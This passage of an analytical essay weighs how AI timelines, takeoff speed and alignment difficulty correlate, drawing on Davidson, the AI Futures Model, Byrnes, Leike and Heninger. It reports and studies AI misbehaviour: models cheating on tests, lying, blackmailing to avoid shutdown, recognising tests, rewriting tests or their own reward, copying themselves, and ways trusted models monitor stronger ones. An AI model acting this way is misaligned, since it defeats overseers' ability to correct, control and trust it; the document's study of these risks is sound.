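The model's dates now look too late. According to AI Futures Project, compute and algorithms both improved faster than Davidson had assumed, and an updated version gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. This makes the simulations with the lower compute requirement more relevant, but it doesn't refute the link between difficulty and takeoff speed.

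### The AI Futures Model

The December 2025 version of the AI Futures Model also links short timelines to fast takeoff. It extends the trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete until AI can do all of a company's coding. After that, progress depends heavily on "research taste", the skill of choosing directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. Even with unlimited coding ability, computing power limits the number of experiments, and better taste gets more out of each one.

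Whether takeoff accelerates depends on a ratio, b. After AI has fully automated its own research, b compares the time that each doubling of research speed takes with the time the previous doubling took, if better taste is the only source of improvement. If the first doubling takes T years, n doublings take

T × (1 + b + b² + … + bⁿ⁻¹).

If the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes b times as long as the one before, ten doublings take 1.6 years when b is 0.7 and 13 years when b is 1.2. With Eli Lifland's median inputs, b was 1.2, so better taste alone would not sustain an explosion. The actual model also includes growing compute, which makes takeoff faster than in this simple calculation.

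Successive doublings sped up in 38% of the simulations. In 17%, b was below 0.7, roughly the value behind the very fast takeoff in *AI 2027*. That share rose to 35% among simulations in which AI reached superhuman coding in 2027, so a feedback loop this strong was about twice as likely when the coding milestone came early.

AI Futures Project gives two reasons why shorter timelines go with faster takeoff. First, some inputs increase the effect of automation both before and after the coding milestone, so they shorten both timelines and takeoff. Second, the forecasters assumed that coding ability and research taste tend to improve at related speeds, so part of the result comes from an assumption about the inputs, as it does in Davidson's model.

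Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the model's creators, was not sure the correlation was right. He suggested that on long timelines, vast amounts of compute would have accumulated, and the first methods to reach the key milestones would probably use it wastefully. Researchers could then make large gains quickly by improving those methods. This is the overhang argument with the added point that an inefficient first AGI leaves more room for rapid improvement than an efficient one.

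METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the complexity of the model, which has 33 parameters, compared with eight in METR's alternative. One uncertain parameter controls whether the length of tasks AI can complete grows faster than exponentially, and changing it could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. Any correlation between dates and takeoff speeds would therefore depend heavily on what the forecasters assume about that parameter.

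Neither model is strong evidence, but both support a positive correlation between short timelines and fast takeoff, at least up to AGI. The best case for a negative correlation concerns the period after AGI, when the stock of chips matters most. If a planner gives short timelines and fast takeoff a 40% chance each and treats them as independent, the combination OpenAI preferred, short timelines with slow takeoff, has a probability of 24%. That rises to 36% at a correlation of −0.5. At +0.5 it falls to 12%, and short timelines with fast takeoff have a probability of 28%. At +0.2 the two combinations are about equally likely, with slow takeoff at 19% and fast takeoff at 21%. Because Davidson's result was so weak for research, a small positive correlation like +0.2 seems easier to defend than +0.5.

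### Why a fast takeoff raises effective difficulty

In the same essay, Altman wrote that "a slower takeoff is easier to make safe". Even people who reject his views on timelines mostly accept this. A fast takeoff makes alignment harder in practice because it leaves less time for safety work and less help from AI in doing it.

A faster takeoff leaves less time for testing. One round of finding a failure, changing the training and testing again might take three months, so a three-year takeoff allows twelve rounds and a six-month takeoff allows two. If each round removes half of the remaining failures, about one in 4,000 is left after twelve rounds, compared with one in four after two.

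AI could speed up the testing too, but some safety work will be hard to accelerate. People may have to judge whether a system's explanation of its behaviour is honest, and their judgement doesn't get quicker when research does, whereas a program can check whether code runs faster. Even if AI accelerated safety research as much as capabilities research, researchers would only complete as many rounds of testing per step of capability as before. Altman's essay called for safety to gain on capabilities, which would require safety research to accelerate more.

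A fast takeoff also makes help from AI less useful. Forethought argues that the most workable ways to prevent an AI takeover use weaker, trusted models to constrain stronger ones. The weaker models can monitor the stronger ones' behaviour, help train them, protect critical computer systems from attack and contribute to alignment research. But people need time to establish that a model is trustworthy. If that takes a year, the trusted model is one doubling behind the strongest model when capability doubles every year, but six doublings behind when it doubles every two months. Six doublings is a 64-fold difference on whatever scale is used to measure capability, and the trusted model may no longer be capable enough to check the stronger one.

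Governments and other institutions may have less warning too. Davidson expected AI to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive work to 100% in about three years, but thought deploying aligned AI across the economy would take closer to ten. He gave a 15% chance that AI capable of disempowering humanity would arrive before AI was adding $3 trillion a year to the world economy, about 3% of its size at the time. Legislators who waited for large economic effects could therefore act too late.

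A slow takeoff is also risky, because it gives more companies and states time to build dangerous systems. Fast takeoff would also go with intrinsically harder alignment if a later kind of AI were both faster to improve and harder to align.

### Signs of acceleration in 2026, and OpenAI's later position

In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on AI's role in its own research (Fortune, 2026). In mid-August, experiments per researcher reached their highest level since the company began tracking them in January 2025. Several teams had stopped holding office hours to help researchers with technical problems because AI agents now handled much of that work. But more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and high-level planning made up a minimal share of the work researchers handed over.

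These figures show more activity, but not necessarily faster progress. A company can run twice as many experiments and learn little more if the extra ones are less promising. In the AI Futures Model's terms, agents were doing much of the coding and technical support while people still supplied most of the research taste. OpenAI also chose which figures to publish.

The 1.7-fold speed-up that Lifland and colleagues derived from METR's November report on Anthropic is closer to a measure of pace, though outsiders cannot check it. Davidson's report includes a formula for comparison. If AI automates a fraction x of research tasks, the rate of research rises by at least

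1 ÷ (1 − x),

because people can concentrate on the tasks that remain. With many AI workers on the automated tasks, his best guess was that the gain could reach the cube of that figure. A 1.7-fold speed-up would then mean that AI had automated somewhere between 16% and 41% of research tasks. Davidson guessed that the figure would be 20% to 40% when his takeoff began. If the METR estimate is right, AI research at Anthropic was near the start of a takeoff by his measure, with most of the acceleration still to come.

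OpenAI's view of takeoff has changed since 2023. Altman's essay treated slow and fast takeoff as open possibilities. In a later post, the company said it no longer expected AGI to arrive as a single dramatic breakthrough and saw its development as continuous. The Decoder described this as a significant revision. But continuous progress can still be very fast. Davidson gave a 15% chance of a takeoff shorter than a year even without any sudden jump.

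By September 2026, OpenAI was reporting its progress in automating AI research, the feedback loop most likely to produce a fast takeoff. This conflicts somewhat with its 2023 case for developing AI early, which rested partly on keeping takeoff slow. Christiano's argument reduces this conflict a little, because introducing research agents gradually gives people experience with weaker ones first. OpenAI also said that people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems".

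Altman's 2023 strategy already recognized that developers might need to slow down together at critical moments, and he suggested that the leading ones agree to limit how fast the compute for new models grows. His overhang argument seems to weigh more against long pauses than short ones, because more chips accumulate during a long pause. If computation per dollar doubles every two and a half years, a six-month pause increases the compute a given budget can buy by about 15%. If worldwide spending on chips also doubles every three years, as Davidson assumed it would during an AI boom, the total increase is about 29%. That is small compared with the 16-fold increase from a ten-year delay, so someone who accepts the overhang argument can still support a short pause during takeoff.

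## Byrnes's argument that a later kind of AI would be harder to align

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how the brain learns, expects a later kind of AI to improve faster and be harder to align than today's. He gave his reasons in two posts in June 2025, *Foom & Doom 1* on takeoff and *Foom & Doom 2* on alignment.

Today's leading AI systems are large language models, which learn mainly by predicting the next word of human-written text. Byrnes thinks they will never reach superintelligence, and he expects a learning algorithm more like the human brain's to get there instead. Nobody has invented that algorithm yet, so it may well reach superintelligence later than many forecasters expect language models to. A planner who is unsure which kind of AI will get there first therefore has a reason to think that superintelligence would be harder to align if it arrived late than if it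 arrived early.

### The brain as evidence for a better algorithm

Byrnes asks whether an AI could found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue with no human help. Groups of people can do this without outside help, while language models need people to assign tasks and keep the project on course. He believes no amount of extra training will remove this need, though he doesn't defend that belief in the posts and accepts that he could be wrong.

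He does argue that a more powerful algorithm is possible, because every human brain runs one. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million units with a similar structure, and he thinks they all use more or less the same learning algorithm. That algorithm has to be simple enough to fit in the human genome, and it can't have changed much since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people used the same kind of brain to survive on the African savannah and later to invent farming, science and computers. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that AI researchers have not found.

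Byrnes argues that this kind of AI could still be undiscovered despite all the money going into the field. He admits that very profitable inventions rarely arrive years later than they could have, but some do, such as wheels on suitcases. A hard problem can also have a simple answer. The Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, has gone unproved for years despite a $1 million prize, and its proof may still turn out to be short. These points are fair, but they don't narrow down when such AI will arrive. In 2025 Byrnes estimated "probably 5 to 25 years", or roughly 2030 to 2050. He didn't want to rule out 2030, because language models went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023.

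The algorithm he has in mind is a form of model-based actor-critic reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a system tries things and receives a numerical reward for good results. A model-based system also learns how its world works, so it can predict what a plan would lead to before acting. One part of the system, the actor, proposes plans, and another, the critic, estimates how much reward each would bring. The system carries out the most promising plan and uses the reward it receives to correct the critic's estimates. Byrnes writes in *Foom & Doom 2* that MuZero, a game-playing program from 2019, is closer to brain-like AI than any language model is.

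### Why takeoff would be sudden

Language models became useful early because they copied what people already knew. A brain-like system would have to work out most things for itself. Byrnes thinks that any obstacle keeping such a system from superintelligence would also keep it from doing anything impressive. Researchers would therefore spend most of their effort on a system that looked unpromising, and once it worked at all, little work would remain to reach superintelligence. He compares such a system to AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Getting AlphaZero to the level of a skilled human took a lot of work, but getting it far beyond that level took little more.

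His guesses are extreme by the standards of the field:

| Quantity | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Research needed to get from "seemingly irrelevant" to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time that would take | 0 to 2 years |
| Hardware needed to train a human-level system | About one consumer graphics card |
| Length of a training run | A couple of weeks |

For comparison, he says that the *AI 2027* scenario has millions of person-years of research, much of it done by AI, over the same stretch of progress.

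This takeoff doesn't depend on AI improving itself. Byrnes uses a formula from the philosopher Nick Bostrom:

speed of improvement = effort applied ÷ difficulty of improving the system.

Most forecasts of a fast takeoff assume that research effort grows enormously as AI joins the work, whereas Byrnes assumes that the difficulty of the research is low. So evidence that AI is speeding up research at today's companies, such as METR's November estimate for Anthropic, is of little use in judging whether his scenario is likely.

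It would also leave safety researchers with few of their usual tools. Tens of thousands of groups could afford to train such a system, so monitoring a handful of large data centres would help only a little. The first superintelligence might appear before anyone had sold or even widely used a weaker version. A careful developer with a big lead could slow down, but Byrnes expects this would gain months at best. He also thinks help from brain-like AI would come too late, because a system able to do useful alignment research could more easily invent superintelligence.

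Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, disagrees in a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*. He expects people to build a weak, inefficient version of the new algorithm first and run it on the huge computer clusters that already exist. They could also combine it with language models, so it would start out as an improvement to existing products. He thinks someone would use a large cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a graphics card.

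Greenblatt also reads the AlphaZero example differently. He estimates that going from a skilled Go player to a strongly superhuman one took 30 to 300 times as much computation, if the system is well designed for each level. That gap is about 5.5 standard deviations on the bell curve of players' skill. For AI in general, he expects ten times the computation to add only about 1.2 standard deviations around the level of the best humans. If that rate held throughout, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take almost 40,000 times the computation.

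Byrnes had tried to answer this kind of objection in advance. He argued that a gradual takeoff needs a bottleneck that lets a system do impressive things but keeps it from superintelligence even after hundreds of person-years of work, and he couldn't think of one. Greenblatt suggests efficiency. The first version might need 1,000 times as much computation as a human brain to match top experts, and closing that gap would take time. Greenblatt's scenario seems more likely, because developers have good reason to use an inefficient system that already works. But the takeoff he describes could still be fast by most standards, and it doesn't make the new AI any easier to align.

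### Why its goals would be harder to set

Byrnes thinks language models are fairly easy to align because imitation gives them human habits as well as skills. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns to continue passages from an enormous body of text. People who write kindly in one situation usually don't become cruel in the next, and a model that copies them tends to be similarly consistent. Later stages of training only have to favour the better patterns over the worse ones.

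Byrnes uses a partly invented example to show how much of a language model's competence comes from imitation. The model's chance of finding a difficult mathematical proof is 1 in 10⁵⁰ before training and 1 in 1,000 after pretraining. Training on human ratings raises it to 1 in 100, and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers raises it to 30%. He credits 99% of the model's competence to imitation. On a logarithmic scale, his numbers give about 95%, since pretraining accounts for 47 of the 49.5 factors of ten, but either way the later training mostly selects from behaviour that is already there.

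A brain-like system would learn about people without copying them. If it watched a man queue for ice cream, it would learn that he wants ice cream and that queuing is how to get it, but this wouldn't make it want to join the queue or see him served. Most people pick up such wishes from each other, which Byrnes attributes to social instincts that evolution built into the brain's reward system. An AI without these instincts could understand people very well and still treat them as obstacles or tools.

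Alignment would then depend entirely on the reward function, the code that scores how good results are. A reward for programs that pass a set of tests also rewards replacing the tests with ones that always pass. A reward based on human approval is the same for a system that avoids bad behaviour and one that avoids being caught. Language models have this problem too, but developers limit how far training on human approval can move them from their pretrained behaviour. A model moved too far typically produces gibberish. A brain-like system would need far stronger training to do anything at all, and a badly chosen reward could produce a capable planner with the wrong goal.

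Even a good reward function might not be enough to align the system. The system chooses plans using its critic, which learned from past rewards and so can misjudge a new kind of plan. The reward that follows would usually correct the mistake, but the correction comes too late if the system has already copied itself to another computer or edited its own reward function.

A brain-like system would also keep learning while it worked, so an AI that was safe in January might have different goals by June. A weaker AI supervising it would have to learn the same new ideas to follow its work, and the supervisor's goals could change in the same way. If the stronger AI had spent six months building a company, the supervisor couldn't judge one of its decisions without learning most of what had led up to it.

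Byrnes still thinks the problem may be solvable. Programmers would write the reward function directly, whereas evolution could shape human behaviour only indirectly. He suspects that the part of the human brain's reward system behind compassion and respect for norms would fit in dozens to hundreds of lines of code, and he is trying to work out those lines as part of his research. He therefore claims that brain-like AI is intrinsically hard to align because a key discovery is missing, and that someone could make that discovery before the AI exists.

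### How the kind of AI links all three variables

Forethought makes a similar point about today's models without relying on the brain. It suggests that the current approach might be unusually safe because pretraining on human text gives a model a deep understanding of human values before anyone tries to train it to follow them. A system that learned only by winning a strategy game such as StarCraft would lack that understanding. AI that arrives soon will probably use the current approach, so Forethought counts this as a reason to think takeover is less likely if timelines are short.

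A worked example with invented probabilities shows how strong the resulting correlation might be. Suppose timelines have a 40% chance of being short, and the first superintelligence is either a language model or a brain-like system. If it is a language model, alignment has a 30% chance of being intrinsically hard and takeoff has a 40% chance of being fast. If it is a brain-like system, both chances are 80%. Suppose also that arrival date, difficulty and takeoff speed are independent once the kind of AI is known.

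| | Short timelines | Long timelines |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the AI is brain-like | 10% | 50% |
| Chance that alignment is hard | 35% | 55% |
| Chance that takeoff is fast | 44% | 60% |
| Chance of both | 17% | 38% |

The correlation is +0.18 between hard alignment and fast takeoff, −0.20 between short timelines and hard alignment, and −0.16 between short timelines and fast takeoff. These correlations are modest, even though the planner thinks brain-like AI is far more dangerous, but they change which combination deserves the most attention. Hard alignment, short timelines and fast takeoff have a 7% chance of occurring together, compared with 10% if the three were independent. With long timelines instead of short, the chance is 23%, compared with 15% under independence.

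The negative correlation between short timelines and fast takeoff conflicts with the small positive one in Davidson's model, which assumes a single path to AGI, but both effects could be real. Suppose language models have a 50% chance of a fast takeoff if they reach AGI early and a 25% chance if they reach it late, with everything else as before. The two effects then cancel out, and the overall chance of a fast takeoff is about 53% whether timelines are short or long.

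This correlation exists only for someone who is unsure what kind of AI is coming. Byrnes is nearly certain, so an early date would hardly change his view of how hard alignment is. He says people should do much the same things whether superintelligence is five or twenty-five years away, and that they should plan for both.

He also rejects the idea that reaching AGI with language models first would make AI safer. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that if language models did reach AGI, it would probably be because developers had removed what makes today's models safe. The systems would learn much more from rewards and less from imitation, and they would keep learning after release. They might then invent brain-like AI themselves. In the example, if the chance that alignment is hard for such a language model is 60% instead of 30%, the correlation between short timelines and hard alignment weakens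 from −0.20 to −0.08.

Short timelines can be more dangerous overall even if alignment is intrinsically easier. Suppose 100 people work on the lie detector that needs 600 researcher-years. If AI arrives in three years, the effective difficulty is 600 ÷ 300 = 2. If a brain-like system arrives in fifteen years instead, and needs a detector that takes two and a half times as much work, the effective difficulty is 1,500 ÷ 1,500 = 1, so the later case is still easier. Forethought also judges that takeover risk is probably lower on longer timelines, despite its point about the current approach.

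That calculation assumes that all fifteen years of work apply to the AI that arrives. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people in AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence. If only five of the 100 researchers prepare for brain-like AI and nobody else's work carries over, they complete 75 researcher-years and the effective difficulty is 20. If half of everyone else's work carries over, the effective difficulty is 1.9, about the same as in the three-year case. Greenblatt expects many current methods to carry over, including training on human ratings and studying a network's internal computations, while Byrnes expects far less to. For someone deciding what to fund, how much work carries over may matter more than when the AI arrives.

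### Evidence that current models are getting easier to align

This argument depends on language models being comparatively easy to align, and some of the people who train them think they are. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he had never been more optimistic. He had been worried a year earlier because the first models trained with a lot of reinforcement learning behaved badly. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o3 often lied, and most of these models would blackmail people in test scenarios to avoid being shut down.

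Leike bases his change of mind mainly on automated audits. One AI puts the model in a difficult situation, such as a shutdown it can prevent only by harming people, and tries to get it to misbehave. Another AI judges the transcript. By this measure, Anthropic's models improved markedly between May and November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5. Starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5, fairly simple changes to the training data reduced harmful behaviour in scenarios such as the blackmail tests to almost zero.

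A model might behave well only because it recognises that it is being tested. Anthropic found that one dataset was making Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise tests, and removed it. The resulting model recognised tests less often and also behaved better, though one would expect it to behave worse if its good behaviour depended on recognising tests. Leike's best guess is that test recognition explains only a small part of the improvement, though he says he can't speak for other companies' models.

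*How hard a problem is alignment*, another optimistic assessment, estimates that solving alignment takes more person-years than developing the steam engine but probably fewer than the Apollo programme. The author has become less worried over the past five years, mainly because of the properties of language models and progress in aligning them, but still thinks only 10 to 20% of the work is done and doesn't expect the rest to be finished in time.

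*The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) reaches a similar view from how models have changed over time. More capable models have been better aligned on several measures, but alignment hasn't improved as fast as the potential harm from a failure has grown.

### What the audits can't settle

Audits find bad behaviour that a judge can recognise, which may be the easier part of the problem. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, considers most current models "pretty well aligned", but titled his 2025 essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. The essay *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine* quotes him as saying that if developers only had to train away easily detectable problems, alignment would be about as hard as building a steam engine, and he would expect them to succeed. It disagrees, arguing that people could fail even at a problem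 of that size if governments and companies don't take the danger seriously enough.

Leike also separates today's models from the ones that worry him. Researchers can still read and understand what current models produce, which lets them create training data and check progress. He compares aligning a superhuman model to improving a score on a test that you can't look at and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks with no clear right answer, where supervision is hardest, and made little progress.

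His plan is to avoid that problem by building an AI that is as good as people at alignment research and trustworthy enough to take it over. Claude already writes nearly all of his team's research code. In an informal poll at Anthropic, alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This could greatly increase the help available before the deadline, which is another reason the current kind of AI may be easier to align. Byrnes doesn't expect language models to become independent researchers, and he thinks brain-like AI would become useful too late.

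A reader commenting on Leike's post pointed out a weakness in the plan, which is that thousands of copies of one model would tend to make the same mistakes, whereas human researchers make different ones and correct each other. Small errors of judgement could enter every stage of the research, from choosing which results to plot to deciding which to follow up, with no independent group to catch them.

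The evidence therefore supports only the claim that developers could correct the faults they could see in the models of 2025, despite a large increase in reinforcement learning. This counts against the prediction that such training would make models uncontrollable straight away. It is weaker evidence about models that people can no longer check, and no evidence about brain-like systems. Most of the evidence also comes from the company that trained the models.

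Moderate difficulty also doesn't mean low risk. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports Greenblatt's estimate that existential risk from misalignment could fall to 7% with heavy investment in safety and the political will for international coordination. He thinks the risk depends strongly on how hard people try. If he is right, safety work could reduce risk a lot even when alignment is not especially hard.

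### Reinforcement learning on long tasks

The advantage Byrnes sees in language models comes from imitation, so it should shrink as more of their behaviour comes from rewards. In *Foom & Doom 2* he divides a model's behaviour into three types: kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal if an opportunity arose, and everything else, such as rudeness or confusion. Suppose, using invented numbers, that their shares after pretraining are 60%, 5% and 35%. Training on human ratings removes the third type, leaving about 92% and 8%. The ratio between the two kinds of kindness stays at 12 to 1 because they look the same to raters.

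Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results is different because it rewards whatever works, including lying or cheating if they help a model finish the task. Byrnes says this makes models more competent but worsens the ratio, and he isn't sure that the worsening can ever be avoided entirely. He did expect it to shrink as companies fixed training tasks that models could complete by cheating. The improvement Leike measured fits that expectation, but an audit can't easily detect the behaviour Byrnes fears most, which by definition looks kind until the model has an opportunity to act otherwise.

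In *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026), Byrnes argued that language models still depend mainly on imitation. Reinforcement learning may use a fifth or more of the computing power in training, but each hour of it gives the model far less information than imitation does. He calculated that even if it took half of the computing power, it might supply only 0.01% of the information. He also pointed out that models still write out their reasoning in mostly readable language. The reward doesn't require this, so if reinforcement learning had transformed the models, their written reasoning should look much stranger by now.

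One commenter replied that the amount of information is the wrong measure, because a model's goals might take very little information to describe and yet matter far more for safety than the thousands of facts it learned from text. Reinforcement learning could leave those facts unchanged and still produce a ruthless agent. The commenter added that pretraining text also includes the words of cruel people and stories about hostile aliens. Byrnes answered that pretraining supplies goals as well as facts. A model trained only on text will continue "I'm cold" with something about putting on a coat, and once it can use tools, such a prediction can become an action. But he agreed that no one can calculate in advance how quickly reinforcement learning would wear away a model's good habits, and he called the commenter's overall view reasonable.

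Another commenter doubted that readable notes prove much, because a model could reason in new ways internally and still report the results in ordinary words. Byrnes accepted that some of this may happen, and claimed only that the models can't have changed completely. Someone who goes from a first course in number theory to current research in the field ends up writing notes that their younger self couldn't follow, and he sees no change of that size in language models.

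His own reply to a different question shows why small changes matter more on long tasks. If a problem takes 20 correct steps, a model that gets each step right 10% of the time will almost never solve it. If training raises that to 95%, the model will solve it 36% of the time, without learning any new kind of step. The same arithmetic applies to bad behaviour. If a model has a 0.1% chance of taking a harmful shortcut at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one in a 500-step task is 39%. At 1% per step, it is over 99%. So a change too small to notice in a short conversation could determine whether an agent can safely work alone for a week.

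Greater use of reinforcement learning could link hard alignment to either long or short timelines. Some of Byrnes's commenters expect companies to run short of new human text within a few years and rely more on reinforcement learning. Language models that reach superintelligence late would then have lost more of the advantage of imitation, so later AI would be harder to align even without a new algorithm. But timelines could also be short because companies scaled up reinforcement learning quickly and it worked, in which case early AI would have lost the advantage too. A planner who accepts Byrnes's argument has good reason to expect hard alignment to go with fast takeoff, but only a weak reason to expect it to go with long timelines.

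## The dispute over a "general factor of doom"

Byrnes bases his expectations about takeoff and alignment difficulty on one theory of how AI will develop. Other people might hold the same pessimistic views for a worse reason, which is that a general sense of doom affects their answer to every question about AI. Heninger (2022) suspected that this happens in AI alignment research when he wrote *Against a General Factor of Doom* for AI Impacts, an organisation that surveys researchers about the future of AI. If he is right, a planner can't conclude that hard alignment goes with short timelines just because the same people expect both.

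### Nine questions about AI

Heninger got the idea from a 2019 survey of climate experts by Dannenberg and Zitzelsberger. The experts who feared severe damage and had little faith in current efforts to prevent it opposed geoengineering (deliberately cooling the planet) more than their colleagues did, although they might have been expected to be the most open to it. Heninger guessed that the experts had first formed an overall sense of how bad things were and then answered each question to match.

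He thinks people should instead answer the specific questions separately, combine the answers into several plausible futures, and only then estimate p(doom), the probability of catastrophe. To find out whether they do, he would ask them questions with no obvious connection, such as how much the Asian monsoon would weaken with 1°C of warming and how much carbon dioxide the United States will emit in 2040. If the same people gave the gloomy answer every time, a general sense of doom would be a likely explanation.

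For AI he listed nine questions. A reader who posts as leogao answered all of them in the comments:

| Question | leogao's answer |
|---|---|
| How long until someone develops AGI? | Probably not long, but very uncertain |
| How sudden will takeoff be after that? | Fast |
| How fragile are good values? Are two similar ethical systems similarly good? | Fragile |
| How hard is it to teach an AI a value system? | Not hard |
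| How hard is it to make an AGI corrigible, so that it lets people correct it or shut it down? | Hard |
| Will simple alignment failures come before catastrophic ones? | Yes, but people won't react enough |
| How likely is human extinction if nobody solves alignment? | Over 90% |
| How hard is it to design good governance of AI research? | Relatively easy, leaving enforcement aside |
| How hard is it to put that governance into practice? | Hard |

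Heninger admitted that he had no good evidence, only a "vague impression" that many people's answers were correlated. He also accepted that some pairs of answers should be correlated. Someone who thinks AGI is simple to build could reasonably expect it to arrive both early and suddenly, and someone who thinks aligning anything is hard could be pessimistic about aligning both AI and governments. But he would be surprised if the answers to all nine questions were correlated. He suggested picking a gloomy or hopeful answer to each question at random and trying to imagine a plausible future that fits. The nine questions allow 512 combinations, and he thought people were concentrating on too few of them.

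He expects real crises to be worse than predicted in some ways and better in others. During the Covid pandemic, he was surprised that it took only two days to design a good vaccine, and equally surprised by how far public health agencies put politics ahead of reasoning about probabilities.

The climate survey gives his suspicion little support, because its results have other explanations. One reader pointed out that geoengineering competes with cutting emissions. An expert who thinks emissions cuts are vital may see geoengineering as a distraction without being pessimistic about everything. Another reader noted that the survey asked whether experts opposed geoengineering, not whether they thought it would work.

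### Which beliefs one model explains

Daniel Kokotajlo replied that timelines, takeoff speed and p(doom) "really should be heavily correlated", and that he was surprised people's views on them weren't more correlated. He accepted Christiano's point about slow takeoff but still expected early AGI to go with fast takeoff overall. He argued that short timelines and fast takeoff each raise p(doom) because they leave the world less time to prepare, react and correct mistakes.

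All of his reasons for a higher p(doom) are about lack of time, so they bear on effective difficulty but not on intrinsic difficulty.

Richard Korzekwa, another commenter, tried to separate the beliefs that one model of AI could explain from those it couldn't. In this model, AGI is an "attractor state", meaning current research will arrive at it by default and with little warning. Someone who believes this has good reason to expect short timelines and a fast takeoff. They should also expect alignment to be hard, a failed first attempt to be damaging, and countries and companies to have trouble coordinating over something that people build suddenly and by accident.

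Korzekwa couldn't see why the same model should lead to four other beliefs that he often found alongside these:

- Warning shots, meaning smaller AI accidents that alert people to the danger, won't improve anyone's behaviour at all.
- Someone will spend heavily on building AGI even if others make a serious effort to prevent it.
- Narrow AI, which can do only particular tasks, makes no strategic difference.
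- The cost of computing power will almost certainly keep falling at about its current rate.

On the third of these, short timelines could explain why narrow AI won't have time to do anything important. But Korzekwa said that people seemed to believe something stronger, that hardly anything short of a superintelligence can steer the world. He said a broad belief that AI, institutions and whole civilisations are hard to align might explain part of the list, but he called the case for strong correlations "iffy".

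Kokotajlo largely agreed. He said these four beliefs should correlate only mildly with views on timelines and takeoff, and proposed measuring the actual correlation to find out how biased people are. Fairly little of the original dispute remains. Both sides accept that some pessimistic beliefs belong together, and the open question is whether people's pessimism spreads to beliefs that don't.

leogao's answers suggest one way to tell. He said they were correlated because they came from one underlying model, yet several of them are hopeful. He expects it to be easy to teach an AI values and relatively easy to design good governance, and he thinks simple alignment failures are already happening. A general mood of doom would probably have made those answers pessimistic too. One person's answers prove little, but the same check would work in a larger survey. Heninger also suggested testing whether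 people who are gloomy about AI are gloomy about other fields. A theory of how AI develops wouldn't explain why someone is also pessimistic about public health.

### Correlation across people and across possible worlds

Even a perfect survey of this kind would show only whether people who expect short timelines also expect hard alignment. To judge how the two are correlated, a planner needs the same forecaster's estimates of both P(hard | short), the chance of hard alignment if timelines turn out to be short, and P(hard | long).

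An invented example shows how different the two can be. Anna is pessimistic about both timelines and alignment, and Ben is optimistic about both, but each thinks early AI would be easier to align than late AI, as Byrnes's argument implies.

| | Anna | Ben | A planner who gives each an even chance of being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of short timelines | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| Chance that alignment is hard | 80% | 20% | 50% |
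| Chance that it is hard if timelines are short | 76% | 12% | 63% |
| Chance that it is hard if timelines are long | 96% | 22% | 37% |

Of the two people, the one who expects shorter timelines also expects alignment to be harder, yet each of them thinks alignment is likely to be easier if timelines are short. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

The planner's column assumes that she gives Anna and Ben equal odds, because she doesn't know whom to believe. If AI arrives early, that is evidence for Anna, and the chance that Anna is right rises from 50% to 80%. Anna also expects hard alignment, so the planner's estimate of P(hard | short) is 0.8 × 76% + 0.2 × 12%, or about 63%. She therefore believes that short timelines go with hard alignment, although both advisers believe the opposite.

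The planner's reasoning is sound if Anna has a theory that explains both of her views, because an early arrival would then support the whole theory. But if Anna is simply gloomy, an early arrival proves her right about the date without making her more credible on alignment. The planner should then keep giving the two advisers equal weight on difficulty. The planner's estimates would be 44% if timelines are short (halfway between 76% and 12%) and 59% if they are long.

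So whether the planner's correlation is positive or negative could depend on whether a general factor exists. This matters most to someone who forms her views by averaging other people's. Someone with her own model of AI can ignore the dispute and get the two conditional probabilities from that model.

### What surveys of AI researchers can show

Heninger looked for the pattern in AI Impacts' 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by checking three pairs of answers. Two pairs compared timelines to human-level AI with measures of takeoff speed. One measure was whether technological progress would be ten times faster two years after human-level AI arrived, and the other was whether AI would be vastly smarter than people by then. The third pair compared the chance of human-level AI within ten years with the chance of human extinction from losing control of it. None of the pairs looked correlated,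 though he didn't report correlation coefficients.

That result fits poorly with both a general factor and Kokotajlo's claim that these beliefs should be heavily correlated. Heninger doubted that it applied to AI safety researchers, who were not the people surveyed. He also couldn't tell whether the respondents had detailed models or no model.

A correlation across people can also be hard to see even when they all believe that short timelines and hard alignment are strongly linked. Suppose they all think alignment has a 70% chance of being hard if timelines are short and a 20% chance if they are long. For a planner who gives short timelines a 40% chance, this amounts to a correlation of +0.5. But if people's estimates of the chance of short timelines range from 20% to 60%, their overall estimates of the chance of hard alignment range only from 30% to 50%. Disagreements about alignment for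 other reasons could easily hide that 20-point difference.

### Forecasts of risk by arrival date

In some forecasts, the same person considers both early and late arrival. Lifland (2022), in *Forecasting thread*, asked readers of two online forums for the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, conditional on AGI arriving in each of five periods. An existential catastrophe usually means human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's potential. He said he knew of no earlier survey that had asked how the risk depends on timelines. The site Metaculus then opened a similar question, *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). Kokotajlo cited a poll and a Metaculus question in his reply, probably these two.

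The table gives the median for the 31 people who answered all five of Lifland's questions, with apparent duplicate votes counted once:

| AGI arrives | Lifland's own forecast | Median of the 31 | Figure on Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|
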